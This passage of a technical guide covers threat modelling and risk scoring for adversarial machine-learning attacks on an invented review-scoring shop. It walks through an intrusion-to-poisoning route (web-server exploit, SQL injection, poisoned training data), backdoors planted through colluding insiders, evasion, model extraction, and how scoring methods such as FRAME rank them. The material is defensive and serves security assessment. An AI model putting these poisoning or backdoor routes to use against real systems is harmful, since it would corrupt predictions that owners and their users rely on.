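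*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which extends the same tool to systems of language-model agents, explains that a rule's conclusion is true whenever all its conditions are true. None of the conditions that Bitton and colleagues publish for evasion or poisoning requires something to be absent, so, as with the selection rule, extra facts can add conclusions but can't remove any.

### From a web server to a poisoned model

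Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the extension on a small network they designed. Its web server and prediction service are reachable from the internet. Its training server and feature store, the database that holds the model's training data, are behind a second firewall. The training server produces a new model every hour to keep up with changing conditions. The web server has a known software flaw, and the feature store is open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database through its ordinary inputs.

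The attacker begins with an internet connection and no access to the training data. One route through the network has five steps:

1. The attacker connects to the public web server.
2. The attacker uses the software flaw to run their own code there, and so takes control of the server.
3. From the web server, the attacker reaches the feature store. The inner firewall allows this connection because the website needs it.
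4. The attacker uses SQL injection to alter the stored data. The model learns from these data, so the attacker now has write access to the training set.
5. Using a surrogate, the attacker prepares poisoned examples and puts them in the store. The next hourly model learns from them and gives the wrong answer for the input the attacker chose.

The first four steps are an ordinary intrusion that a security team could find without knowing anything about machine learning, but the team would see only a tampered database. The extension lets them see that the tampering also changes the predictions users receive. They can also see where to stop the attack, for instance by repairing the web server or blocking its connection to the feature store.

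The tool found a second route to the same result, a wrong output for a chosen input. An attacker posing as a legitimate client queries the prediction service and uses the decisions it returns to evade the model. This route does not depend on a software flaw, so repairing both servers would not close it.

The researchers built the flaws into their network and analyzed only one threat and two techniques. The demonstration shows that the rules can link an intrusion to an attack on a model, but it can't show how often real networks contain such a chain. When they describe the route, they concentrate on access to the data, although the poisoning rule also requires the attacker to alter the labels and have data for a surrogate. An owner who copied the example would need to check those conditions separately.

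### The list for the review shop

The review shop's real answers aren't public, so this profile is invented to fit what Shapira and colleagues published. The owner fears manipulated scores, whether for one review or for all of them, but not delays or theft of the model. The false buyer can post reviews and see where they rank, but can't see their scores. The shop trained its model once, on published reviews that staff had picked and graded. The model's parameters and source code are private.

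| Attack class | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box evasion by queries | Included | The buyer can post a review, see where it ranks and try again |
| Evasion with a surrogate | Included | The buyer can train a surrogate on published reviews |
| Model extraction | Included | The owner doesn't fear theft, but a copy would serve as a surrogate |
| Property inference | Included | It could reveal what kinds of reviews the staff picked, which would help to build a surrogate |
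| Data reconstruction | Superseded | The buyer can already read the published reviews |
| White-box evasion | Excluded | The buyer doesn't know the parameters |
| Targeted poisoning | Excluded | The buyer can't alter the training data |
| Untargeted poisoning | Excluded | The buyer can't alter the training data |
| Backdoor through training data | Excluded | The buyer can submit a trigger but can't teach the model to respond to it |
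| Poisoning through the model or its source code | Excluded | The buyer can't alter either |
| Membership inference | Excluded | The reviews are public, and no attack on the list needs to know whether staff used a given one |
| Energy-latency attack | Excluded | The buyer could attempt it, but the owner doesn't fear delays |

Property inference is on the list only because the policy is to keep disputed attacks. According to Bitton and colleagues, evasion with a surrogate requires some knowledge of the data's statistical properties, which property inference could supply. But Grosse and colleagues would treat the attack as unavailable, and a buyer can learn much about the data by reading the site. An owner short of time could reasonably leave property inference until last.

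Five of the exclusions depend on access or knowledge, and someone at the shop could check them. The exclusions of membership inference and energy-latency attacks depend on what the owner fears. If the owner started to worry about slow pages, energy-latency attacks would join the list even if the system hadn't changed. The owner should record which kind of reason each exclusion depends on, because that determines which changes would make it out of date.

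The exclusions that depend on access also assume that the shop's other defences work. If the review form had the same kind of flaw as the feature store in Bitton and colleagues' network, a false buyer with some skill could alter the training reviews before the next version of the model, and the owner would have to consider poisoning again. The same flaw might let the buyer change the stored scores directly, which would be easier than poisoning, so the owner would have good reason to repair it in either case.

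### Changing one answer at a time

Suppose the shop starts retraining its model every week on whatever buyers submit, and staff grade the new reviews. This adds targeted poisoning, untargeted poisoning and backdoors through the training data to the list of attacks, without removing any. The review form now gives the buyer both kinds of access that a backdoor needs.

Because staff assign the grades used as labels, the buyer can use only clean-label versions of these attacks. Bitton and colleagues' rule would still exclude poisoning with a surrogate, since the buyer can't alter the labels, but Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning as a separate attack. Their view is safer to follow because researchers have demonstrated such attacks. If the labels came from readers' "helpful" votes instead, the buyer could alter them and so meet Bitton and colleagues' condition too.

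If the shop in the original profile also printed each review's quality score next to it, the list of attack classes would not change. Black-box evasion was already available to a buyer who could see only the order of the reviews, and the scores would let the buyer meet another of that attack's requirement sets. Exact scores make both evasion and copying easier, but a list of classes alone would not show this. The list should therefore also record which requirement sets the actor meets.

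Publishing the model's weights adds white-box evasion to the list, because the buyer can then compute exact gradients. Model extraction, evasion with a surrogate and property inference are superseded, since the buyer has the real model and no longer needs to build an imitation. Black-box evasion is still somewhat useful because a review may first have to pass a spam filter, which isn't included in the published weights and which the buyer can study only by posting reviews. Poisoning remains excluded because the buyer can read the weights but can't change the shop's copy.

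Some attacks become possible only when two answers change together. If the shop both publishes its model's weights and retrains on buyers' reviews, the buyer can use the model's gradients to calculate which fake reviews would do the most damage in training. Bitton and colleagues list this as white-box poisoning, which requires full knowledge of the system and write access to its training data.

### Attacks missing from the catalogue

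The selection rule can return only attacks that are in the catalogue. Vassilev and colleagues say that their catalogue isn't exhaustive and that NIST intends to update it. MulVAL has the same limitation. According to *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022), the tool's original rules covered a limited set of attacks, and researchers have been adding others since its introduction in 2005. When Gandhi and colleagues wrote their MulVAL extension, they found no standard database of language model vulnerabilities, so they started one.

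AI can speed up the writing of rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) presents rules that an AI model first drafted from plain-language descriptions, while MulVAL still does the reasoning. This could shorten the time between when an attack is published and when it is added to a rule base, but someone has to describe the attack first.

Gaps can also reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Grosse and colleagues found that in about 10% of the systems they surveyed, outsiders could see a model's outputs but couldn't submit their own inputs. They knew of only one paper that had partly studied model extraction under those conditions. A false buyer who learns from the order of other people's reviews is in much the same position, so the lack of published attacks is weak evidence of how well this approach would work.

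An owner can look for attacks that the catalogues miss by going through the actor's capabilities one by one and considering what harm each could do. Suppose that buyers can report a review as abusive and that the shop hides any review with five reports. A false buyer with five accounts could hide a competitor's honest praise without deceiving the scoring model. This achieves what the owner fears, but none of the catalogues would list it because it isn't an attack on machine learning.

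### Unknown answers

Owners often can't answer every question about access. Some people who skipped access questions in Grosse and colleagues' survey may have preferred not to answer, but others probably didn't know the answers.

Treating "don't know" as "no" is dangerous because it can leave relevant attacks off the list. The owner can instead derive the list twice, once with "yes" for every unknown answer and once with "no". More access never removes an attack, so every attack on the shorter list belongs there whatever the true answers are, and any attack missing from the longer list can be left out.

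A question is worth investigating if the longer list contains classes of attack that the shorter one lacks. If the shop's owner doesn't know whether a contractor retrains the model on buyers' reviews, the longer list has three additional kinds of poisoning, and a phone call to the contractor would settle the question. Whether the site reveals exact scores doesn't change the classes on the list, so that question can wait until someone designs the tests.

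### Actors who work together

A profile that covers one actor at a time can miss attacks that two actors could carry out together but neither could alone. If actors with capabilities and knowledge P₁ and P₂ cooperate, the owner has to compare each requirement set with the combined set P₁ ∪ P₂.

Suppose the shop's staff are picking and grading reviews to train a new version of the model. A false buyer can write reviews that contain a trigger word but can't get them into the training set. An employee can pick and grade reviews, but the shop's rules bar staff from posting any. Together they can plant a backdoor and use it. If the owner filled in one of Shapira and colleagues' questionnaires for the buyer and another for the employee, neither would cover their joint attack.

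Checking every pair takes little work when there are few actors. Four actors make six pairs, and the owner can skip any pair with no plausible reason to cooperate. Sometimes one actor only needs to pass on information. For example, an engineer who sends the model's weights to a seller makes white-box evasion available to that seller.

### Access that changes over time

Actors can also meet the requirements in a set at different times. A false buyer might plant a trigger while the shop is retraining on buyers' reviews and use it months later, after the retraining has stopped. A derivation based only on current access would exclude the backdoor because buyers can no longer alter the training data, but the model may still respond to the trigger it has already learned.

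The owner should include past access if its effects could have lasted. Write access to training data counts for as long as the shop uses a model trained on those data, or a later model built from it. Read access counts for as long as the information stays accurate. Query access ends when the account is closed, because the account can't submit new reviews, although the account holder still knows how the old ones ranked.

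The list also needs revising when the system changes. A new retraining schedule, a new source of labels, a different base model or a page that displays more information can each change an answer in the profile. The people who make these changes may not think of them as security decisions. For example, if a product manager adds a "helpful" button and the engineers later train the model on the votes, strangers could gain control of the training labels.

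## Scoring and ranking the attacks

The review shop's list has four attack classes, and would have seven if the shop retrained its model on buyers' reviews. Most classes have several variants, and each variant needs its own test. An owner with one engineer and a month for testing needs to know which attacks to test first. The selection rule doesn't rank them, because it only separates the attacks an actor could attempt from those they couldn't. One attack on the list might take a false buyer an afternoon and another a year.

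The obvious way to rank the attacks is to multiply each one's estimated likelihood by its estimated severity. FRAME, the method that Shapira and colleagues tried on the review shop, does this and produces a score from 0 to 10. They published the questions, the formulas and the highest scores for six systems, so anyone can follow the calculation and see which assumptions affect the result.

### What goes into a score

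The owner answers 33 questions. Eleven are the severity ratings described earlier, and 18 cover feasibility factors, the conditions that make an attack easier or harder. These include how easily the actor can alter the training data, what feedback the system gives its users, and how often the owner retrains the model. Each of these 29 answers becomes a number between 0 and 1. The last four questions cover the model's architecture, task, type of data and field of use.

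A fixed table then links 78 attack variants to the factors they depend on and the outcomes they cause. Shapira and colleagues built it from the research literature with help from experts. Decision-based evasion, in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions, depends on four factors when done digitally: how easily the attacker can submit inputs, what feedback they get, how thoroughly the owner checks incoming data, and whether developers define some of the model's features by hand. A clean-label backdoor prepared on a surrogate model depends on ten, including access to the training data and the retraining schedule.

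### Feasibility

The feasibility of an attack a starts as the product of its factor scores:

F(a) = ∏ Score(f), over all factors f that a depends on

The method calculates this once for digital attacks and once for physical ones, each time with a different factor for how easily the actor can change the model's input.

Multiplying the factor scores makes sense when an attacker needs every condition to hold, but it lowers the scores of attacks that have many factors. If every factor scores 0.8, an attack with four factors gets 0.41 and an attack with ten gets 0.11. Some of that difference depends on how finely the questionnaire divides the conditions.

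Multiplying also treats the factors as independent. Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of getting a password that opens both the training data and the labels. An owner who reads the scale as a probability answers 0.5 to both questions, and the product is 0.25. But the employee gets both kinds of access or neither, so the true chance of getting both is 0.5. The method therefore underrates attacks by people who can meet several conditions in one step, as insiders often can.

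Next, the method takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

N(a) = (log(F(a) + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose three attacks have products of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.08. The table ignores ε and shows the effect of adding a fourth attack to the catalogue.

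| Product F | N with three attacks | N with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 |

The attack at 0.08 rises from 0 to 0.5 after the addition, although nothing about the system or the actor has changed. Its risk score was zero before, even though the actor could carry out the attack.

Adding the fourth attack can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose every attempted attack succeeds, the attack at 0.32 has a severity of 0.5, and the attack at 0.08 has a severity of 1. Multiplying N by severity gives them scores of 0.33 and 0 with three attacks in the catalogue, but 0.42 and 0.5 with four. An owner who compares this year's scores with last year's therefore has to use the same catalogue both times or keep the original products.

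The constant ε also affects the scores, and Shapira and colleagues don't give its value. If the catalogue contains an attack with a product of zero, that attack sets the minimum at log ε. The attack with a product of 0.08 then gets an N of 0.68 if ε is 0.001, but 0.90 if ε is one billionth, which is almost as much as an attack eight times as feasible.

The physical version has another problem in a system that handles only text. In the questionnaire for the review shop, the suggested answer to the question about physical manipulation is "Not Possible". If that answer counts as zero, every physical product is zero, so max equals min and the formula divides zero by zero. The software presumably treats physical feasibility as zero in this case.

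### Success rates from published papers

Feasibility measures how well the actor meets an attack's conditions, but an attack can still fail when those conditions are met. To estimate how often attacks succeed, Shapira and colleagues collected success rates from papers published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract the details of each attack. A paper that tested white-box and black-box versions of an attack in two fields produced four records.

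For each attack, the method looks for records that match both the attack and the owner's system. If it finds exact matches, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step, groups the records it finds into batches and calculates a weighted average:

SR(a) = Σ(Bᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Bᵢ is the average success rate in batch i, and wᵢ is a preset weight that is larger for closer matches. If a close batch averages 90% with a weight of 0.5, and a looser one averages 60% with a weight of 0.25, the estimate is 80%. The number of records in a batch doesn't affect its weight, so a batch with one paper can count as much as one with fifty.

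The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8. That average doesn't show which details were wrong, which matters because a mistaken success rate would affect the scores, while a mistaken publication year would not.

Researchers' choice of topics is probably a greater problem. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the dataset and cybersecurity for another 21%. Attacks on integrity make up more than 80% of the records and attacks on availability only 4%. For models that process language, 94% of the records concern integrity and most of the rest concern privacy. This leaves very few records at most of energy-latency attacks on text, so the review shop's scores for these attacks probably rely on results for other kinds of data.

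Success rates also mean different things for different attacks. If half the candidate records were in the training data, random guesses about membership are right half the time, so a 55% success rate for membership inference is barely better than chance. A 55% success rate at evading a spam filter, however, would alarm the filter's owner. Putting both rates into the same formula makes membership inference look more effective than it is.

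### Severity and the final score

An attack may cause several of the eleven outcomes. The paper prints this formula for their combined impact:

I(a) = ∏ (1 − Score(i)), over all outcomes i that a causes

Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the outcomes, but their formula makes it fall. For severities of 0.8 and 0.5, it gives (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. They probably meant one minus this product, which is 0.90. They posted the paper on 24 August 2025, and no corrected version seems to have followed.

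The published scores suggest that the error is only in the printed formula. Decision-based evasion scored 7.48 in two systems and 5.984 in two others, and 7.48 × 0.8 is exactly 5.984. This is consistent with the owners rating the severity of a wrong output at 1 for the first two systems and 0.8 for the other two, with the same likelihood for all four. Under the printed formula, a severity of 1 would have produced a score of zero. The owners' answers are confidential, so nobody outside the project can confirm this.

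If this explanation is right, the success rates may also have been less specific to each system than intended. The estimated likelihood was 0.748 for a model that ranks product images, a model that finds malware in email and two models that score text. These systems differ in the features that the method uses to find matching records, yet their estimates may all have come from the same general pool of papers.

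The corrected formula still has a drawback, because it treats severities as if they were independent probabilities. Untargeted poisoning causes three of the eleven outcomes. If an owner rates each of them at 0.4, the combined impact is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, almost the same as for an evasion attack whose single outcome the owner rates at 0.8. The owner might not agree that three minor outcomes are about as bad as one major outcome.

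The remaining steps are simple. For digital and physical attacks separately, likelihood is feasibility times success rate:

L = N × SR

The method then combines the two likelihoods and multiplies the result by impact:

L(a) = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

S(a) = 10 × L(a) × I(a), up to a maximum of 10

For example, a digital attack with no physical version might have a feasibility of 0.67, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.8. Its likelihood is then 0.6, and its score is 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8. With the printed impact formula, it would score 1.2.

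### Rules that force a score to zero

An attack can get a positive score even when it is impossible. Feedback that consists only of decisions counts for more than zero, so an attack that relies on exact scores would keep a positive product. Shapira and colleagues therefore added two rules:

- A score-based attack gets zero unless the actor receives scores, or has full access to the model's workings, during training or use.
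- A white-box attack gets zero unless the actor has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings.

The review shop reveals only the order of its reviews, which the questionnaire classifies as decisions. The rules therefore remove every score-based attack. They also remove white-box evasion, since the false buyer doesn't know the model's parameters.

No similar rule covers training data. The question about how easily the actor can alter it has five answers, from "very easy" to "very hard", but none for "impossible". If "very hard" scores above zero, poisoning still gets a score for a shop where buyers have no influence on the training data, but if it scores zero, an attack that is difficult but possible is excluded. The question about retraining likewise runs from "always" to "very rarely", with no answer for a model that its owner will never retrain.

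An owner can avoid this by applying the selection rule first and scoring only the attacks that remain. But removing attacks can change the highest and lowest feasibility values, which can change the scores of the remaining attacks. So the owner should finalize the list before calculating anything, and recalculate every score if the list changes.

### The review shop's ranking

The next table shows the five highest scores that Shapira and colleagues report for the shop, and the scores for the same attacks after the shop uses adversarial training as a defence.

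| Attack | Score | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based evasion | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion with a surrogate | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Energy-latency attack guided by processing times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Energy-latency attack with a surrogate | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Decision-based model extraction | 2.682 | 2.682 |

One of the paper's charts assigns these scores to the wrong attacks, making an energy-latency attack appear to rank first. The pairings shown here match the detailed descriptions in the paper's text and a later chart.

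In the energy-latency attack, which ranks third, the false buyer measures how long each review takes to appear and uses those times to craft reviews that are slow to process.

The selection rule left energy-latency attacks off the list for an owner who didn't fear delays. The ranking here places them third and fourth, because any severity above zero keeps an attack in the ranking. Both results are reasonable, but an owner who is only slightly worried about slow pages may prefer the ranking, since it keeps these attacks visible without putting them first.

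The differences among the three lowest-scoring attacks are too small to matter. If the five severity answers run evenly from 0.2 to 1, which would fit the ratio of 0.8 above, raising one rating from "low" to "medium" multiplies an attack's score by 1.5, enough to put any of the three ahead of the other two. The lead of the two evasion attacks is more secure, because lowering the severity of a wrong output from 0.8 to 0.6 would still leave them at 4.49 and 4.19.

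Treating the result as two groups is therefore safer than treating it as a ranking from first to fifth. An owner can test how stable the ranking is by moving each answer up and down one step and noting which attacks change places.

### Adding a defence

To show how a defence changes the ranking, Shapira and colleagues searched for papers that measured how often attacks succeed after adversarial training. They then multiplied each affected score by that success rate:

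S′(a) = S(a) × SR_after(a)

The two evasion attacks fell to 30% of their earlier scores, and the other three stayed the same because adversarial training doesn't address them.

This formula appears to count success rates twice, because S(a) already includes the success rate without the defence. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time before adversarial training and still succeeds 30% of the time afterwards. The defence has achieved nothing, yet the formula would cut the score by 70%. It should replace the old rate with the new one:

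S′(a) = S(a) × SR_after(a) / SR_before(a)

The two versions agree only if the attack always succeeded before the defence was added. If decision-based evasion had a likelihood of 0.748, as the published scores suggest, its success rate before the defence was between 0.748 and 1. Its corrected score is then between 1.80 and 2.40, still below model extraction's. The error makes the defence look somewhat better than it is but probably doesn't change the attack's rank.

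### How owners and experts judged the rankings

For each of the six systems, developers and researchers who worked with it completed the questionnaire. Shapira and colleagues then showed them the most critical attacks and asked whether they agreed that these were the greatest risks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning reviewed the same output, discussed it and completed a single questionnaire together. The last column gives their ratings of overall accuracy out of 10.

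| System | Threat actor | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review scoring | False buyer | Decision-based evasion | 5.984 | 9 |
| Malware detection in email | Outside sender | Decision-based evasion | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Malicious devices | Clean-label backdoor with a surrogate | 7.0 | 10 |
| Product image ranking | Seller | Decision-based evasion | 7.48 | 8 |
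| Satellite beam control | Infected devices | Decision-based evasion | 7.389 | 10 |
| Product relevance scoring | Seller | Decision-based evasion | 5.984 | 8 |

The owners agreed with the rankings in all six cases, though for the image system they endorsed only the top three attacks as the most critical. The experts rated overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. For individual attacks, their average ratings were 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance.

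These ratings show that knowledgeable people find the rankings plausible, but not that the rankings are correct. Everyone saw the output before giving an opinion, and a list that looks sensible is easy to approve. The three experts rated jointly, so each system has one expert opinion rather than three. The owners judged only the top attacks, so they had little chance to notice a serious attack that the method had ranked too low. The evaluation also didn't test whether the attacks worked on the systems.

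The evaluation also didn't compare the method with a simpler one. Decision-based evasion came first in five of the six systems, so an owner who always put it first would have matched the method's top choice in those five without any questionnaire. The mobile network is more informative. A backdoor came first there, evidently because the system retrains on traffic that the attacker's devices can generate. A stronger evaluation would have experts rank the attacks before seeing any scores, then measure how closely the two rankings agree.

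The experts found one important gap, which is that the questionnaire doesn't ask how many queries the actor can make. Attacks that need many queries are easier to detect. At the shop, decision-based evasion could require many published reviews, while a buyer who practises on a surrogate model might post only a few. The two attacks' scores differ by less than 7%, so even a small penalty for the number of queries would put the surrogate attack first.

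### Severity scores from paired comparisons

Bitton and colleagues, who used attack graphs to derive an actor's access from a network, instead scored the severity of attack techniques in general. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) similarly gives software flaws a standard severity from 0 to 10. Bitton and colleagues' scores depend mainly on how much an attacker needs in order to use a technique, and they asked eight experts to weight each requirement.

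People find it hard to weight twenty items consistently all at once. They do better when they compare two at a time, but twenty items make 190 pairs. The analytic hierarchy process, a method for group decisions, reduces the work by sorting the items into a tree, so that experts compare only items in the same branch. Two branches of ten need 45 comparisons each, plus one between the branches, for a total of 91.

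A typical question asked which is harder for an attacker to obtain, data similar to the training data or control over what a sensor measures, and by how much. The experts answered on a nine-level scale. Suppose an expert judges A twice as hard to obtain as B, and B three times as hard as C. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In general, the answers form a table in which a_ij is how many times as important item i is as item j, and the weights w are the solution of:

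Σⱼ a_ij wⱼ = λ wᵢ, for every i

Here λ is the largest number for which such weights exist. If the answers fit together perfectly, λ equals the number of items, n. Contradictions make it larger, so the process measures them with:

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

The consistency ratio is CI divided by its average for random answers. If the expert above also says that A is only twice as hard to obtain as C, although the other two answers imply six times, the ratio is about 0.12, which is over the usual limit of 0.1. Bitton and colleagues asked experts who exceeded the limit to revise their answers, so the low final ratios don't show that the experts found the questions easy.

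The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), where values above 0.6 count as strong. Access to the deployed model's file received a weight of 0.144 and access to similar data only 0.004, so needing the file lowers an attack's severity far more than needing similar data does. Disclosing information (0.081) and tampering (0.066) counted as worse than denying service (0.024). The experts also thought attacks were much harder to carry out when the owner compares each new model with the old one on live traffic before adopting it.

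The severity of an attack combines the weights of everything it requires and causes. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Model extraction by queries | 8.0 |
| Decision-based evasion | 7.9 |
| Black-box membership inference | 7.7 |
| Score-based evasion | 7.6 |
| Evasion with a surrogate trained on the real training data | 7.6 |
| Evasion with a surrogate trained on similar data | 7.1 |
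| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Black-box targeted poisoning | 6.3 |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

Decision-based evasion ranks near the top here too, again because the attacker needs so little to carry it out. Poisoning scores low because the attacker needs write access to the training data. Model extraction ranks first, but it was fifth for the review shop. The experts gave information disclosure a high weight for systems in general, while the shop's owners worried about manipulated rankings.

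The two methods also score surrogate-based attacks differently. In the email system, Shapira and colleagues scored evasion higher when the surrogate used similar data (6.867) than when it used the real training data (6.481), because the real data are harder to get. Bitton and colleagues scored it lower with similar data (7.1) than with the real data (7.6). Yet they include the attack that uses similar data among the most severe, which is hard to reconcile with its score.

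A general severity score can mislead the owner of a particular system. Decision-based evasion has a higher severity score than score-based evasion because it needs less feedback. But an attacker who sees the model's output scores can use either attack, so the ranking doesn't mean that showing them to users is safer. White-box evasion has a severity score of 6.9 because parameters are usually hard to obtain, but anyone can obtain them if the owner has published the model. Severity scores are most useful for choosing between attacks when the owner knows little about the system, and facts about what an attacker can access should override them.

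### Likelihood without motive

Shapira and colleagues describe the product of feasibility and success rate as the likelihood of successfully carrying out an attack. Because the questionnaire leaves out motive, the product is closer to the chance that an attack would work if the actor tried it. A seller and a teenager with the same access would get the same scores, whatever their motives.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) is more cautious. It uses evidence about the owner's controls to judge whether an attack is feasible, and warns against reading the result as a probability or a forecast. It also assumes that an attacker with the necessary access can keep trying. That fits the false buyer, who can post several fake reviews and may need only one to succeed.

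An owner who wants to compare a risk with the price of a defence needs an estimate in money, which a score of 5.984 can't provide. *cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* (2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly simulates whether attacks happen and how much they cost, drawing values from ranges that an analyst supplies, to produce a distribution of losses. The average loss from a ransomware attack on a machine learning system came to about $1.6 million a year. Unlike a single score, the simulation can show uncertainty, but someone still has to estimate how often attacks happen, and records of real attacks are too patchy to settle that.

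### Scoring a whole path

Scoring each attack separately also undervalues attacks that matter mainly as a step towards others. Two healthcare studies from March 2026 score complete routes to a goal instead. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* multiplies likelihood by impact for the route most likely to succeed under realistic conditions. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* gives each step a CVSS-based rating of how easily an attacker could exploit it, combines the ratings into a score for the route, and recalculates that score after adding a control.

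For the review shop, one route would be to copy the scoring model, use the copy to write a fake review, and post it. This route leads to a manipulated ranking, so copying the model no longer scores low just because the owner doesn't fear theft. A defence that makes copying harder would lower the score of this route, but not of one in which the buyer posts reviews and sees how they are ranked. Scoring routes takes more work because someone has to draw them first, and a route that nobody thought of gets no score.

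### Scoring the owner's controls

Some tools rate the defender instead of the attacks. RAID-AI, a free web tool released in October 2026, assesses how well an organisation could resist ransomware attacks on its AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was developed over two years by Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, who help lead a project on listing the components of AI systems at OWASP, the security guidance organisation. Security teams rate their own controls from 0 to 5, covering both general controls, such as recovery and staff training, and AI-specific controls, such as data and tool protection. The tool then displays weaknesses and lets users map attacks using catalogues such as ATLAS.

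Karimi says ransomware attacks on AI systems are slowly beginning to happen. Her examples are a 2025 report of ransomware groups using data poisoning, and hackers' claims in June 2026 that they had stolen AI models used by the drug company Novo Nordisk.

The team supplies the ratings itself, and RAID-AI doesn't connect to the organisation's systems to verify them. Shapira and colleagues' questionnaire has the same weakness, since an owner who overrates the shop's data checks will lower the scores of the attacks those checks should stop. But the two tools support different decisions. A low RAID-AI rating for recovery shows that the shop needs better backups, whichever attack makes them necessary. It doesn't help the shop choose between testing for evasion and testing for model extraction, and a shop with perfect backups could still have a scoring model that ranks a well-worded fake review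 first.

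## From an attack class to a test

Evasion ranks first for the review shop, but it is too broad to test directly. One tester might spend an afternoon rewording reviews by hand, while another might run automated searches for a month with access to the model's parameters. These tests would measure different things. To turn an attack class into an attack strategy, the owner has to specify enough details that two testers would run roughly the same test.

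Fixing the details also makes it possible to disprove the result. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that claims about a defence without a threat model are often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. "Our model resists evasion" could be either. If the attacker may submit anything, some text will surely get the wrong score and disprove the claim. If the owner may dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, no result can disprove it.

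### Six details to fix

Each detail follows from an answer in the profile. The table shows this for two attacks from the shop's list. Its numbers are invented to fit the false buyer.

| Detail | Answer it comes from | Evasion by posting reviews | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method family | What the buyer knows and what feedback they get | Rewording guided by a review's position | Training a surrogate on public reviews |
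| Access | What the buyer can reach | Posts reviews and sees where they rank, but sees no scores | Reads the site and posts nothing |
| Limit on changes | What the buyer needs the review to do | The review must praise the product and look genuine | None, since the buyer alters no input |
| Budget | Prices, accounts and the buyer's means | 40 posts | 20,000 public reviews and a week of computing |
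| Success criterion | The harm the owner fears | A fake review stays in the top three for a day | The copy orders 90% of review pairs as the shop does |
| Stopping rule | The risk the owner will tolerate | 29 campaigns of 40 posts without a success | More computing no longer improves the copy |

The figure of 40 posts is based on a buyer who would spend £200 on products that cost £5 each. The 90% figure has a weaker basis, because the owner can't know how good a copy has to be before it helps the buyer. It would be better to test the whole route by writing fake reviews with the copy's help and checking where the real model ranks them.

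The 29 campaigns follow from the owner's risk tolerance. Suppose the owner can accept a 10% chance that a campaign succeeds. If the true chance were p, then n independent campaigns would all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The owner wants this to be below 5% when p is 10%, which requires:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9 ≈ 28.4

An owner who could accept only a 1% chance that a campaign succeeds would need 299 campaigns, so the testers would have to work on a private copy of the site. The calculation applies only to the strategy they tested, and a cleverer campaign might succeed more often.

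For attacks that run a computational search, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether doubling the number of steps raises the success rate. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time after 500 steps and 35% after 1,000, the search hasn't finished, and a longer one would probably succeed more than 35% of the time.

Testers who try several methods should also combine the results for each input. Suppose one method lifts the first 50 of 100 fake reviews to the top and another lifts the other 50. Each has a success rate of 50%, but a buyer who can try both succeeds every time. The share of reviews that the model resists is therefore:

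(1/n) Σₓ minₐ r(a, x)

Here r(a, x) is 1 if the model resists method a on review x and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, averaging first and then picking the best method would give 50% instead of the correct 0%. Every extra attempt still counts towards the buyer's 40 posts.

Testers also need to use only the access the strategy allows. If a tester reads exact scores from an internal log, the test result may be worth knowing, but it doesn't show what the false buyer could do.

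### Why a small distance is often the wrong limit

The limit on changes needs the most care, because many papers and tools assume one that fits few real attackers. They give the attacker an ordinary input x, chosen at random, and allow any altered input x′ that satisfies:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a distance, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A common way to measure the distance is to take the largest change to any single feature. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.03, the attacker could make each pixel slightly lighter or darker but couldn't cover any part of the picture.

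This rule came from a surprising finding in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later proposed robustness to small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, report that well over fifty papers on defences used the rule, but that they couldn't find one compelling case in which a real attacker's changes had to be undetectable. Papers on such defences only occasionally gave real-world examples. Perhaps the most common was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars, but somebody who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over.

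Gilmer and colleagues describe five limits, from the strictest to the loosest. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Limit | Example | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input has changed | None found | An edit to a given review that no reader could spot |
| The content stays the same | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy | A given review in new words |
| The input looks genuine | A disguise that doesn't alert a guard | Any believable review |
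| The input carries a payload | Spam with its advertisement, malware that works | Any text that praises the kettle |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone | Any text at all |

The false buyer has to meet two of these limits, since the review must praise the kettle and look genuine. Neither limit involves a distance from an original review, which may not exist because the buyer can write the review from scratch.

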